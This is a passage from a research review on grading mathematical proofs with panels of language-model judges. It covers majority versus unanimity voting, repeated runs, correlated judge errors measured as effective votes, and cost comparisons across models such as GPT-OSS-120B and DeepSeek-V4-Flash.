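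Changing the written standard had little effect on the judges. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's grades and the human grades was 0.69 with the expert scheme and 0.67 with the course-specific one. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges largely apply their own standard for a good proof. The evidence is indirect because no human graded with the course-specific scheme, so it is unknown how much the grades should have changed. The judges did respond a little, as DeepSeek-V3 failed 16.1% of sound proofs instead of 12.3%.

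Agreement between experts varies widely as a result. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas from 0.48 to 0.83 between pairs of people who graded graduate-level graph theory proofs, although the set has only 11 proof problems. The model judge and the human graders disagreed most on long-winded or nearly complete proofs, where the grade depends most on the grading standard. The two experts who graded Ospanov and colleagues' planted errors reached a weighted kappa of only 0.76, even with a shared marking scheme.

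Adding judges can help settle a dispute about whether a step is true if the extra judges are able to find the flaw. In a dispute about grading standards, extra votes only show which standard is most common among the judges, and a panel of strict judges will reject a proof that the human graders were told to accept. A test of a panel can distinguish the two kinds of dispute by having each judge identify the step it objects to and label it as either false or just unproved.

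## Tests of panels and repeated votes on mathematical proofs

Verga and colleagues claimed that a panel of small judges agrees better with people, shows less favouritism and costs less. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested a similar panel on 1,000 human-graded olympiad proofs. The panel agreed with the human grades about as well as two much more expensive models did, but no better than its own best member. Grayzel had expected a majority vote of several cheap models to be the safest choice.

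### Three judges with different biases

The proofs come from IMO-GradingBench, the dataset in which Huang and colleagues examined disputed human grades. They are attempts at 30 problems with reference solutions, and each attempt has a human grade from 0 to 7. Grayzel gave the judges the reference solution but not the marking scheme, and counted grades of 6 and 7 as passes. The results therefore apply to judges that can consult a correct proof, and Grayzel makes no claim about grading without one.

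Grayzel used one random sample of 200 proofs to choose the judges, their settings and the majority rule, then tested them on a separate sample of 200. Neither step used the remaining 600 proofs.

The panel consisted of three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Google's Gemma-4-31B. They were cheap for their accuracy and had different biases. On the first sample, Gemma's grades averaged 0.55 points above the human grades, GPT-OSS's 0.17 above, and DeepSeek's 0.79 below. Grayzel hoped these biases would offset one another in a majority vote.

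When a panel has one lenient judge and one strict one, the third judge often decides the outcome. For example, if Gemma passes a proof and DeepSeek fails it, GPT-OSS casts the deciding vote.

### Agreement with the human graders

The table shows how often each judge's pass or fail verdict matched the human verdict on the 200 test proofs. Grayzel later ran the cheap judges three more times on the same proofs, and the third column gives the average of all four runs.

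| Judge | First run | Four-run average | Kappa, first run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 85.1% | 0.716 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 88.1% | 0.664 | $0.70 |
| Panel, majority rule | 85.5% | 87.4% | 0.673 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | – | 0.680 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | – | 0.655 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 81.0% | 0.568 | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | – | 0 | $0 |

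The panel did not beat its best member in the first run or on the four-run average. GPT-OSS was the best member in the first run, matching the human verdict on 175 of the 200 proofs, which was its best result of the four runs. The panel and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched it on 171. DeepSeek had the highest four-run average of any member, and the panel was less than a point behind it.

Grayzel also tested whether the panel was worse than the expensive judges, counting it as "no worse" if a 90% confidence interval excluded a deficit of five percentage points or more. The interval for the panel's difference from Opus ran from −3.0 to +3.5 points, so the panel passed. It also passed when Grayzel accounted for proofs of the same problem not being independent. However, the data are also compatible with a deficit of two or three points. Opus and Gemini each ran only once at each setting, so chance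 may have raised or lowered their results.

Naik and colleagues found that small judges missed more flaws than frontier models when all of them graded blind. Grayzel suggests that the gap closed here because the reference solution left the small judges with less to work out themselves. This explanation fits the earlier evidence on reference solutions, although the two studies used different models and proofs.

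The small judges then graded the entire benchmark. Human graders had passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs. The last column follows from the precision and recall.

| System | Agreement | Precision | Recall | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 0.815 | 0.812 | 63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 0.716 | 0.889 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 0.640 | 0.953 | 183 |
| Panel, majority rule | 86.3% | 0.744 | 0.912 | 107 |
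| Panel, unanimity rule | 87.9% | 0.855 | 0.777 | 45 |

With majority voting, the panel passed 44 more flawed proofs than DeepSeek did alone, but also 34 more sound ones. The other two judges were more lenient and could outvote DeepSeek when it correctly rejected a proof. Someone who mainly wanted to keep flawed proofs out would have done better with DeepSeek alone.

The majority vote improved on GPT-OSS, the judge in the middle. Grayzel's figures for the 600 unused proofs imply that Gemma passed every proof that DeepSeek passed, and that the two overruled GPT-OSS 36 times. By the human grades, they were right 29 times and wrong 7 times. DeepSeek alone was still right on three more of the 600 proofs than the panel.

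### Majority or unanimity

Moving from majority to unanimity cut false acceptances from 107 to 45 and raised false rejections from 30 to 76, without reducing overall agreement with people. A unanimity rule is always at least as strict as a majority rule with the same judges, so the move could not have increased false acceptances or reduced false rejections.

Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity only while analysing the results, and so predicted, before grading the 600 unused proofs, that unanimity would beat the other ways of combining the judges. The prediction failed because unanimity and majority both matched the human verdict on 87.3% of these proofs. The trade-off between the two kinds of error did reappear, with unanimity having higher precision (0.861 versus 0.776) and majority having higher recall (0.923 versus 0.783). Grayzel therefore recommends unanimity when false acceptances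 are harmful and majority when keeping sound proofs matters more.

Gemma added almost nothing to the unanimity rule. On 999 of the 1,000 proofs, requiring only DeepSeek and GPT-OSS to agree gave the same verdict as requiring all three. The judges also tended to miss the same flaws. All three passed 45 of the flawed proofs, compared with about 3 expected if their errors had been independent.

Some of those 45 false acceptances come from the grading scale. The prompt allowed the judges to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and human graders had given 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or a 5. A judge that considered a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 counted as a pass. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a grader with the same four grades and treats 6 as equivalent to a human grade of 4, 5 or 6. On that reading, the judges used the scale correctly, but Grayzel counted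 their partial credit as a pass. Even so, anyone who used the panel as a filter would have let those incomplete proofs through. The other 13 false acceptances had human grades of 3 or less and made up about 4% of the proofs the panel passed unanimously.

The missing grades matter more when the aim is to measure partial progress. Opus's and Gemini's rankings of the 200 test proofs were closer to the human ranking than the panel's was, with rank correlations of 0.715 and 0.714, against 0.654 for the panel. The panel's correlation rose to 0.765 on the full benchmark, which Opus and Gemini did not grade, so their advantage may have come from the small sample.

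Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the human grades. Grayzel had GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges, grade 40 of the 121 proofs on which the unanimous panel and the human graders disagreed, without seeing either side's grades. It agreed with the humans on 22 proofs and with the panel on 18, and its decision often depended on a technical question, such as whether a proof could cite a classical theorem without proving it. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, but if even a quarter of the 121 disputed human grades are wrong, that is about 30 errors. The majority panel and DeepSeek were only 10 proofs apart on the full benchmark, so these grades can't establish which was better.

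Even the unanimity rule would be a poor filter where correct proofs are rare. The panel unanimously passed 6.8% of the proofs that people had failed and 77.7% of those that people had passed. At these rates, if only 20 of 1,000 proofs were correct, the panel would pass about 67 flawed proofs and 16 correct ones. About four out of five proofs that got all three votes would be flawed.

### Insurance against choosing the wrong judge

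The best evidence for the panel comes from ProofBench, a second dataset, which contains 435 proofs. Grayzel had the same three judges grade them, again with a reference solution and without a marking scheme. Experts had passed only 94 of these proofs, so the raw agreement rates are not comparable with those on IMO-GradingBench. The table compares kappas instead.

| System | IMO-GradingBench | ProofBench | Average |
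|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.717 | 0.609 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.668 | 0.684 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.604 | 0.730 | 0.67 |
| Panel, majority rule | 0.711 | 0.746 | 0.73 |
| Panel, unanimity rule | 0.725 | 0.644 | 0.68 |

The ranking of the single judges reversed completely between the two datasets. DeepSeek was the best on IMO-GradingBench and the worst on ProofBench, while Gemma went from worst to best. A developer who chose DeepSeek for its results on the first dataset would have got a kappa of 0.609 on the second. The majority panel was within 0.006 of the best single judge on the first dataset and slightly ahead of the best one on the second, so its average across the two was higher than any member's.

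DeepSeek's strictness explains much of the reversal. Its recall fell from 0.812 on IMO-GradingBench to 0.606 on ProofBench, so it rejected about two in five of the correct proofs there. The other two judges could overrule it under the majority rule, but under the unanimity rule its rejection alone was enough to fail a proof, and the panel's recall fell to 0.585.

A developer with enough human grades from the new dataset could pick the best judge for it, but this can take many grades. GPT-OSS led in the first run on the 200 test proofs, while DeepSeek led on the full 1,000. When human grades are scarce, a developer can use a majority vote instead of choosing one judge from too little data.

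The 2024 panel offered the same protection in question answering. There is less evidence for the proof result, because Grayzel ran each judge only once on ProofBench and the panel's lead over Gemma there was only four proofs. The result also depends on the choice of judges. Grayzel deliberately chose judges with offsetting biases, and three lenient judges would not have corrected each other's leniency.

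### Running one judge several times

A panel of three judges grades each proof three times. Comparing it with a single judge that also grades each proof three times shows how much of the panel's benefit comes from having different judges. Grayzel's repeated runs on the 200 test proofs allow this comparison. The panel's figures below are averages over four runs.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | Unanimity of three |
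|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.1% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.1% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.0% | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| Panel of all three | – | 87.4% | 90.2% |

Taking the majority vote of three runs did not improve GPT-OSS's agreement with people, but requiring all three runs to pass a proof raised it from 85.1% to 88.8%. This is nearly three quarters of the gain from replacing a single GPT-OSS run with the unanimous panel. GPT-OSS sometimes passed a flawed proof in one run and failed it in another, and the stricter rule removed many of these accidental passes. DeepSeek was already strict, and under either rule it did about as well as the unanimous panel. A few proofs did not get a valid grade from every run, so differences of one percentage point or less in this table mean little.

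Mixing judges also did not consistently make the results steadier than using one. The standard deviation between runs was 1.4 percentage points for the majority panel, 2.4 for DeepSeek, 2.2 for GPT-OSS and 1.1 for Gemma. The unanimous panel had the lowest, at 0.9. Some of this variation may come from the service Grayzel used to access the models, which sends each request to one of several hosting companies. One company handled about 93% of Gemma's requests, while ten shared DeepSeek's.

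A majority vote over repeated runs makes an error less likely only if the judge makes that error in less than half of its runs. Suppose a judge passes a flawed proof in 20% of its runs. A majority of five independent runs will pass it only about 6% of the time. But if the judge passes the proof in 80% of its runs, the majority will pass it about 94% of the time, so voting makes the mistake more likely.

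GPT-5 passed 7 of the 48 flawed olympiad proofs that Mahdavi and colleagues gave it, and taking the majority of five gradings did not help. If GPT-5 had merely been careless, five attempts should have caught most of the errors, so it may have missed the same errors each time.

In other cases, some runs find the flaw but the majority outvotes them. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that at least one of several gradings by the same model often identified the mistake. They therefore had the model compare its own written gradings and choose the most convincing one, then took a majority vote over five such choices. This way, the model can choose a grading that correctly identifies the flaw even if most gradings missed it. On the 2025 contest proofs, the method raised the precision of GPT-OSS-120B from 46% to 54%, so nearly half of the proofs it passed were still flawed, and lowered its recall from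 99% to 91%. The precision of Qwen3-30B rose from 22% to 31%.

Repeated votes have added little when judges give detailed grades. The gains from ProofGrader's five votes and from the 16 votes that Ospanov and colleagues collected were small compared with those from a marking scheme or a better grading method.

### Choosing the best proof with several judges

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested how well combinations of different judges choose the best of eight proofs of the same problem. The test had 60 problems, and o4-mini wrote all the proofs. Each judge graded every proof several times, and the researchers averaged the results across judges. The combined judges generally did no better than the best single judge, and often did worse.

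The one exception was a combination that included a small model trained on other proofs from the same corpus as the test. Mahdavi and colleagues think this model had adapted to that kind of proof and so supplied information the others lacked. If so, the gain may not carry over to proofs from other sources.

Having one judge grade each proof repeatedly helped in choosing among the eight proofs, up to about 20 to 30 gradings per proof. A single pass/fail grading often leaves several proofs tied, and the share of gradings that pass each proof can separate them. Repeated votes can therefore help in choosing a proof even when they barely change pass/fail verdicts.

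A mixed panel also loses one of its advantages when the task is to choose one of eight proofs. A lenient judge that adds a point to every grade still ranks the proofs in the same order and chooses the same one. Offsetting that bias with another judge therefore doesn't help, and a combination can do better only if the judges detect different flaws. The negative result on choosing proofs is thus compatible with the benefit of a majority vote on ProofBench, where a strict or lenient judge could put many proofs on the wrong side of the pass mark.

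### Debates and trained combinations

Judges can discuss a solution or check each other's work instead of voting independently, and a program can learn how much weight to give each judge. So far, these more complicated methods have not done better on mathematics.

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares several grading methods on IMO-GradingBench and on a set of solutions to Putnam competition problems. In G-Eval, the judge writes out the steps of its evaluation and then assigns a score. In Chain-of-Verification, it drafts an assessment, writes questions to check the draft, answers them and revises the assessment. In Debate, several model instances argue about the grade. All three consistently did worse than simpler methods. The most reliable method was a single grading with a prompt to compare the solution explicitly with a reference answer. Measured by correlation with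 human grades, it was among the top three methods for all five models tested and the best for three of them.

These results are evidence against debate and long chains of checks, but weaker evidence against a panel like Grayzel's, whose members grade separately and never see each other's reasoning. In a debate, one judge can lead another to drop a correct objection. The success of explicit comparison suggests that a developer should try a better prompt with a reference before paying for more judges.

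A related 2026 paper, *Mixture of Graders*, compares 13 grading methods on 1,000 annotated solutions and on IMO-GradingBench. Explicit comparison was again the best method on average, but in hindsight a different method would have been best for 76% of the problems. The paper cites this as evidence that choosing a method for each problem could improve grading. The figure is hard to interpret, because if 13 equally good methods differed only by luck, any one of them would fail to come first on about 12 problems out of 13, or 92%. The benefit of choosing depends on whether a program can predict the best method for each problem before seeing the human grade.

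In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) found that a learned combination of judges can do worse than a single judge. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each geometry problem. Other models, trained to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct, scored each solution, and a weighted vote then chose the answer. On 81 problems, the vote chose the correct answer 59.3% of the time with the best single scoring model, and 52.3% with a program that had learned to combine nine sets of scores. Yue and Qu attribute the gap to weak models that diluted the scores of the strong ones, and to a training set too small for the program to learn which models were reliable.

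A simpler combination, three copies of one scoring model trained from different random starting points, beat the best single model by 1.23 percentage points, or one problem out of 81. In tests with eight solutions per problem, such combinations beat the average of their members by 1.15 to 2.58 points. This helps someone who doesn't know which member is best, but beating the average is easier than beating the best member.

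The geometry experiment concerns only final answers. In a separate check, Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 examine 195 solutions with correct answers, and it rated the reasoning as properly supported in only 12.

### Favouritism and cost

Little is known about whether a panel reduces favouritism when it grades proofs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a third of the proofs in ProofBench, so Grayzel could check whether the DeepSeek judge graded them more leniently than proofs from other companies' models. The judge passed fewer proofs than the experts did from each of the three solvers, but the gap was smallest for DeepSeek-R1, at 2.8 percentage points (about 4 proofs), compared with 4.8 points (about 7) for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.9 points (about 10) for o3. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but the numbers are too small to distinguish it from chance.

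The other two judges on the panel come from the makers of o3 and Gemini, so each of the three models was graded by a panel that included a judge from its own company. Such a panel might treat the three more evenly than one judge would, but a fourth model from another company would have no such judge. The 2024 experiment measured how evenly a whole panel treated the models it graded, whereas Grayzel's check covers only one member. The claim that panels treat models more evenly, which was part of the original case for them, is still untested on proofs.

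The evidence on cost is much clearer, and it agrees with the 2024 result. At May 2026 prices, Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 19 times as much as the panel, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting cost about 4 times as much. The panel is cheaper because its judges are small, though using several of them offsets some of the savings. GPT-OSS alone cost less than a fifth as much as the panel. Running it three times would cost $0.96 per 200 proofs, compared with $1.73 for the panel, and would provide much of the benefit of unanimity.

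A developer can also spend extra money on letting one judge reason for longer. On the first sample, GPT-OSS agreed with people on 72% of proofs at its lowest reasoning setting and 84% at its highest, a larger gain than any vote produced in Grayzel's tests. Gemini's agreement did not improve with about four times as much reasoning, which raised its cost from $7.07 to $28.61. A developer would therefore have to test whether longer reasoning helps each judge.

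Grading with a panel can still require expert time, which is the largest cost. The MathArena project, which tests models on recent mathematics, graded proofs from the 2026 USAMO with a jury of model judges based on the 2024 panel. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues write in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that they were concerned model judges' biases would make comparisons between models unreliable. They reviewed every solution by hand after the jury had finished.

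## Why several judges can count as fewer votes

A vote corrects one judge's mistake only if most of the other judges get that item right. In Grayzel's test of three judges from different makers, all three disagreed with the human verdict on 57 of the 1,000 olympiad proofs, according to a calculation from the published error rates. If their errors had been independent, at the same error rates, all three would have been wrong on about four proofs.

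### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem applies to a group voting between a right and a wrong verdict. It assumes that each voter is right more than half the time and that the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake on an item makes another's no more likely. If the voters are also equally accurate, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

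Suppose three independent judges are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. Nine such judges would reach 98%.

Voting makes errors more likely when each judge is wrong more often than right. A judge can be right on most of a dataset and still be wrong on most of the flawed proofs in it. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, passed 72% of the flawed university-level proofs in one test. A majority vote of three independent judges with that error rate would pass about 81% of them.

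To see what happens when the second condition fails, suppose all three judges fail together on 15% of the items and err independently on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, so each must be right on 0.80 / 0.85 = 94.1% of the remaining items. The majority is right on 99.0% of those, which gives

0.85 × 0.990 = 0.842

Voting now adds 4.2 percentage points instead of 9.6. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise accuracy above 85%, because they all fail on the same 15% of cases.

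### Counting effective votes

Effective votes express this overlap as a number of independent judges. In the derivation, each verdict scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of one judge's score is v, and the average correlation between two judges' scores is r. An r of 0 means their errors are uncorrelated, and an r of 1 means they always err on the same items.

The average score of k judges has a variance of

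(kv + k(k − 1)rv) / k² = (v / k)(1 + (k − 1)r)

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the judges' own variances, and the second comes from the k(k − 1) covariances between them. An average over n independent judges would have a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine judges and r = 0.391, n is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 effective votes. As the number of judges k grows, n approaches 1 / r, so at this correlation a panel of any size has at most about 2.6 effective votes. In the example with shared failures on 15% of items, r is 0.71, and the three judges provide 1.24 effective votes.

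The number of effective votes describes the variance of an average, which does not determine how often a majority is right. In both panels below, for example, each of the three judges is right 80% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.25, so both panels have two effective votes.

| Number of judges who are wrong | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% of items | 56% of items |
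| One | 12% | 36% |
| Two | 24% | 0% |
| Three | 0% | 8% |
| Majority is right | 76% | 92% |

Panel A's majority does worse than a single judge, while Panel B's does better than three independent judges would. If these were all flawed proofs, requiring a unanimous vote to pass one would reverse the comparison, because Panel A would pass none and Panel B would pass 8%.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that error rates and pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every member of a group is wrong. All 67 models in the study gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 competition problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. Standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.6%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and some of them could have defective reference answers, but the result shows that a low average correlation does not rule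 out errors that every model shares.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four datasets test language inference. On MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. The correct label for each item is the most common choice among 100 people. On the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two replies to a prompt. Each test used 1,000 items.

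The table's last column shows the estimated accuracy the panel would have had if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently. Kohli let those patterns vary with each item's difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about it.

| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
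| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four added only 0.22.

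Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had made their errors independently, the error rate would have been about 0.02%.

Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the items. But the judges had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language-inference datasets.

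Choosing judges from different families barely helped. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, effective votes fell to 1.93, because the strongest judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

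Asking the judges to reason step by step made the overlap worse. The correlation on MNLI rose from 0.391 to 0.456, effective votes fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Changing the wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output made almost no difference to the correlation.

Kohli also tried to improve the panel's accuracy by combining the same votes differently. One method gave more weight to judges that had been more accurate on other items. Another, Dawid–Skene, estimated each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without using the correct labels. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent judges. A third method, which accounted for the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

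*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) takes a similar approach, giving less weight to judges whose errors depend on those of others, and reports higher accuracy than majority voting. Kohli's mixed results suggest testing any such weights on new data before relying on them.

Kohli argues that none of this contradicts the 2024 panel result, because the earlier study compared the panel with an average judge. That study's main comparison was actually with GPT-4, but the two results are still compatible because a panel can beat one particular large judge, or its own average member, without beating its best member.

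These tasks are very different from proof grading. The texts are short, many labels record a majority opinion, and the judge doesn't have to follow a chain of deductions. Kohli's figures show how little a panel can add when its judges' errors overlap, but the amount of overlap on proofs has to be measured separately.

### More judges or less similar ones

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 judges to grade questions from the same three language-inference datasets. The panel had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's panel of nine judges. By the formula, those values correspond to average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49.

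Two other ways of counting gave higher numbers. Li and colleagues also estimated how many randomly chosen people it would take to match the full distribution of human answers as closely as the panel did, and got 2.3 to 3.8. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human answers were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. These two measures distinguish between wrong labels, which matters when there are three labels. A pass/fail grade has only one wrong value, so the earlier, lower count is probably the better guide to grading proofs.

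The choice of members mattered more than the size of the panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. This raised their third measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can be more useful than a strong one that repeats the others' mistakes, but finding such a judge requires items with known answers.

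Errors can overlap partly because the same items are hard for many judges. In *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), models judged how plausible it was that a certain person would perform a certain action, such as a referee catching a soccer ball. The models did worst on sentences near the boundary between plausible and implausible, where people also disagreed most. Even the best model correctly judged only 57% of the sentences meant to be somewhat implausible. The study tested everyday knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about mathematics.

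A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge set-ups, or about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every one of its members. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, a much larger difference than Kohli found, so adding a judge from another family was more useful there than adding another prompt for the same judge. Whether a panel beats its best member depends on how much the members differ in quality and how much their errors overlap.

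### Correlated errors in mathematics and code

Grayzel did not report the correlations between judges' errors on olympiad proofs, but the published precision, recall and agreement rates are enough to calculate them.

| Pair of judges | Both wrong, out of 1,000 proofs | Expected if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B | 72 | 20 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B | 75 | 25 | 0.37 |
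| GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B | 104 | 31 | 0.50 |

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.43, so the three judges counted as about 1.6 independent votes. If their errors had been independent, their majority would have matched the human verdict on 93.1% of proofs instead of 86.3%. On flawed proofs alone, the average correlation was slightly higher, at about 0.49. Grayzel had chosen judges with opposite biases, which probably kept the overall correlation down, since a lenient judge and a strict one tend to make mistakes on different proofs.

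The judges' errors may overlap less than these figures suggest, because one wrong human grade counts against every judge that graded the proof correctly. Suppose three judges err independently on 10% of proofs and the human grade is wrong on a random 5%. The judges' apparent errors then have a correlation of 0.25, although their real errors are uncorrelated. The panel's coarse grading scale may also explain 32 of the 57 proofs on which all three judges were wrong, leaving 25 that it does not explain.

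Judges of computer programs overlapped less. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) studied votes by seven judges from seven companies and found average correlations of 0.28 on two sets of basic programming problems and 0.26 on a harder set. With a correlation of 0.28, seven judges count as about 2.6 effective votes. The judges read each program without running it, so, as in proof grading, they had to follow the logic of a solution.

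Several studies have measured models as solvers, which is only indirect evidence about judges:

- Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured correlations on benchmarks that mostly test mathematics and science. The average was 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between families.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* concerns rough numerical estimates. This 2026 paper reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models, which makes 30 models worth 1.65. Removing suspect answers from the key changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so a faulty key was not the main cause.
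- *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compares five models on 500 everyday calculation problems. The highest correlation was 0.65, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

Despite these correlations, voting works well for final answers in competition mathematics. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the most common answer among Liu's four models from different families was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common answer from 32 attempts by one model. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer. Their wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, so even two or three models with the right answer could outvote them.

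Pass/fail verdicts can't scatter in this way. If three judges each misread a different line of a flawed proof, all three still vote to pass it. Liu's success with answers therefore does not carry over to panels that vote on proofs, even if the correlation between models is the same.

Models also give the same wrong answer when there are only a few to choose from. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, most questions had nine wrong options, and the figures were 42% and 13%.

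Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked correct answers wrong when they differed from its own. If stronger models continue to share more errors, replacing every judge on a panel with a newer model could improve each judge without making the panel's vote much more useful.

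### When a different judge helps

For two judges, the share of flawed proofs that both pass depends on three numbers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' rates of false acceptance and r is the correlation between those errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

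In Grayzel's test, DeepSeek passed 9.6% of the flawed proofs and GPT-OSS passed 18.2%, and their errors on those proofs had a correlation of 0.46. By the formula, both judges would pass 1.7% of the flawed proofs by chance and another 5.2% because their errors are correlated. That total matches the 46 of 659 flawed proofs that both passed. If their errors had been independent, both would have passed only about 11.

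A judge from a different family may have a lower r but a higher rate of false acceptance, and the two changes can cancel out. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models and simple factual claims, such as which of two numbers is larger. They used small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

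Someone choosing a second judge for proofs should therefore compare how many flawed proofs each candidate and the first judge both pass. Simply choosing a judge from a different company is a poor substitute for measuring this.

### How one flawed step could mislead every judge

In the earlier problem of minimising 1/x + 4/y with x + y = 1, one solution gave 8 instead of 9 because it combined two true inequalities that can't both be equalities at the same point.

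Valid solutions to many similar problems use the same pair of inequalities. Models from different makers learn from much of the same public mathematics, so several judges could recognise the method, confirm each inequality and fail to check whether equality is possible. Their agreement would reflect one shared tendency, and a majority vote would pass the flawed solution with as much apparent confidence as a correct one.

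This explanation is an inference. Grayzel's results show that judges often pass the same flawed proofs, but not that they accept the same bad step for the same reason. Some proofs may be long or difficult, giving each judge many chances to make its own mistake.

Other evidence makes a shared cause plausible. Liu looked at science questions on which all the models gave the same wrong answer, and found that the models had applied a common convention or rule of thumb where it didn't fit, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed another. In the tests of single proof judges, models of different sizes and makers repeated flawed arguments as if they had checked them, or filled in missing steps without saying so. Settling whether the judges' errors share a cause would require comparing their explanations proof by proof, which those tests did not do.

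Judges can also reject sound mathematics for bad reasons. Shu describes a program that counts the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For n greater than 1, it uses the formula 18 × 10ⁿ⁻², which is correct:

10ⁿ⁻¹ + 9 × 10ⁿ⁻² − 10ⁿ⁻² = 18 × 10ⁿ⁻²

The terms count the numbers that start with 1, those that end with 1, and those that do both. The panel nevertheless rejected the program by four votes to three, and one of the four judges who rejected it justified its vote with its own mistaken derivation. Shu concludes that a confident wrong derivation can convince a judge as easily as a right one. A single example can't show how often this happens, or whether the other three who rejected the program made the same mistake.

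### What robust averaging can and cannot fix

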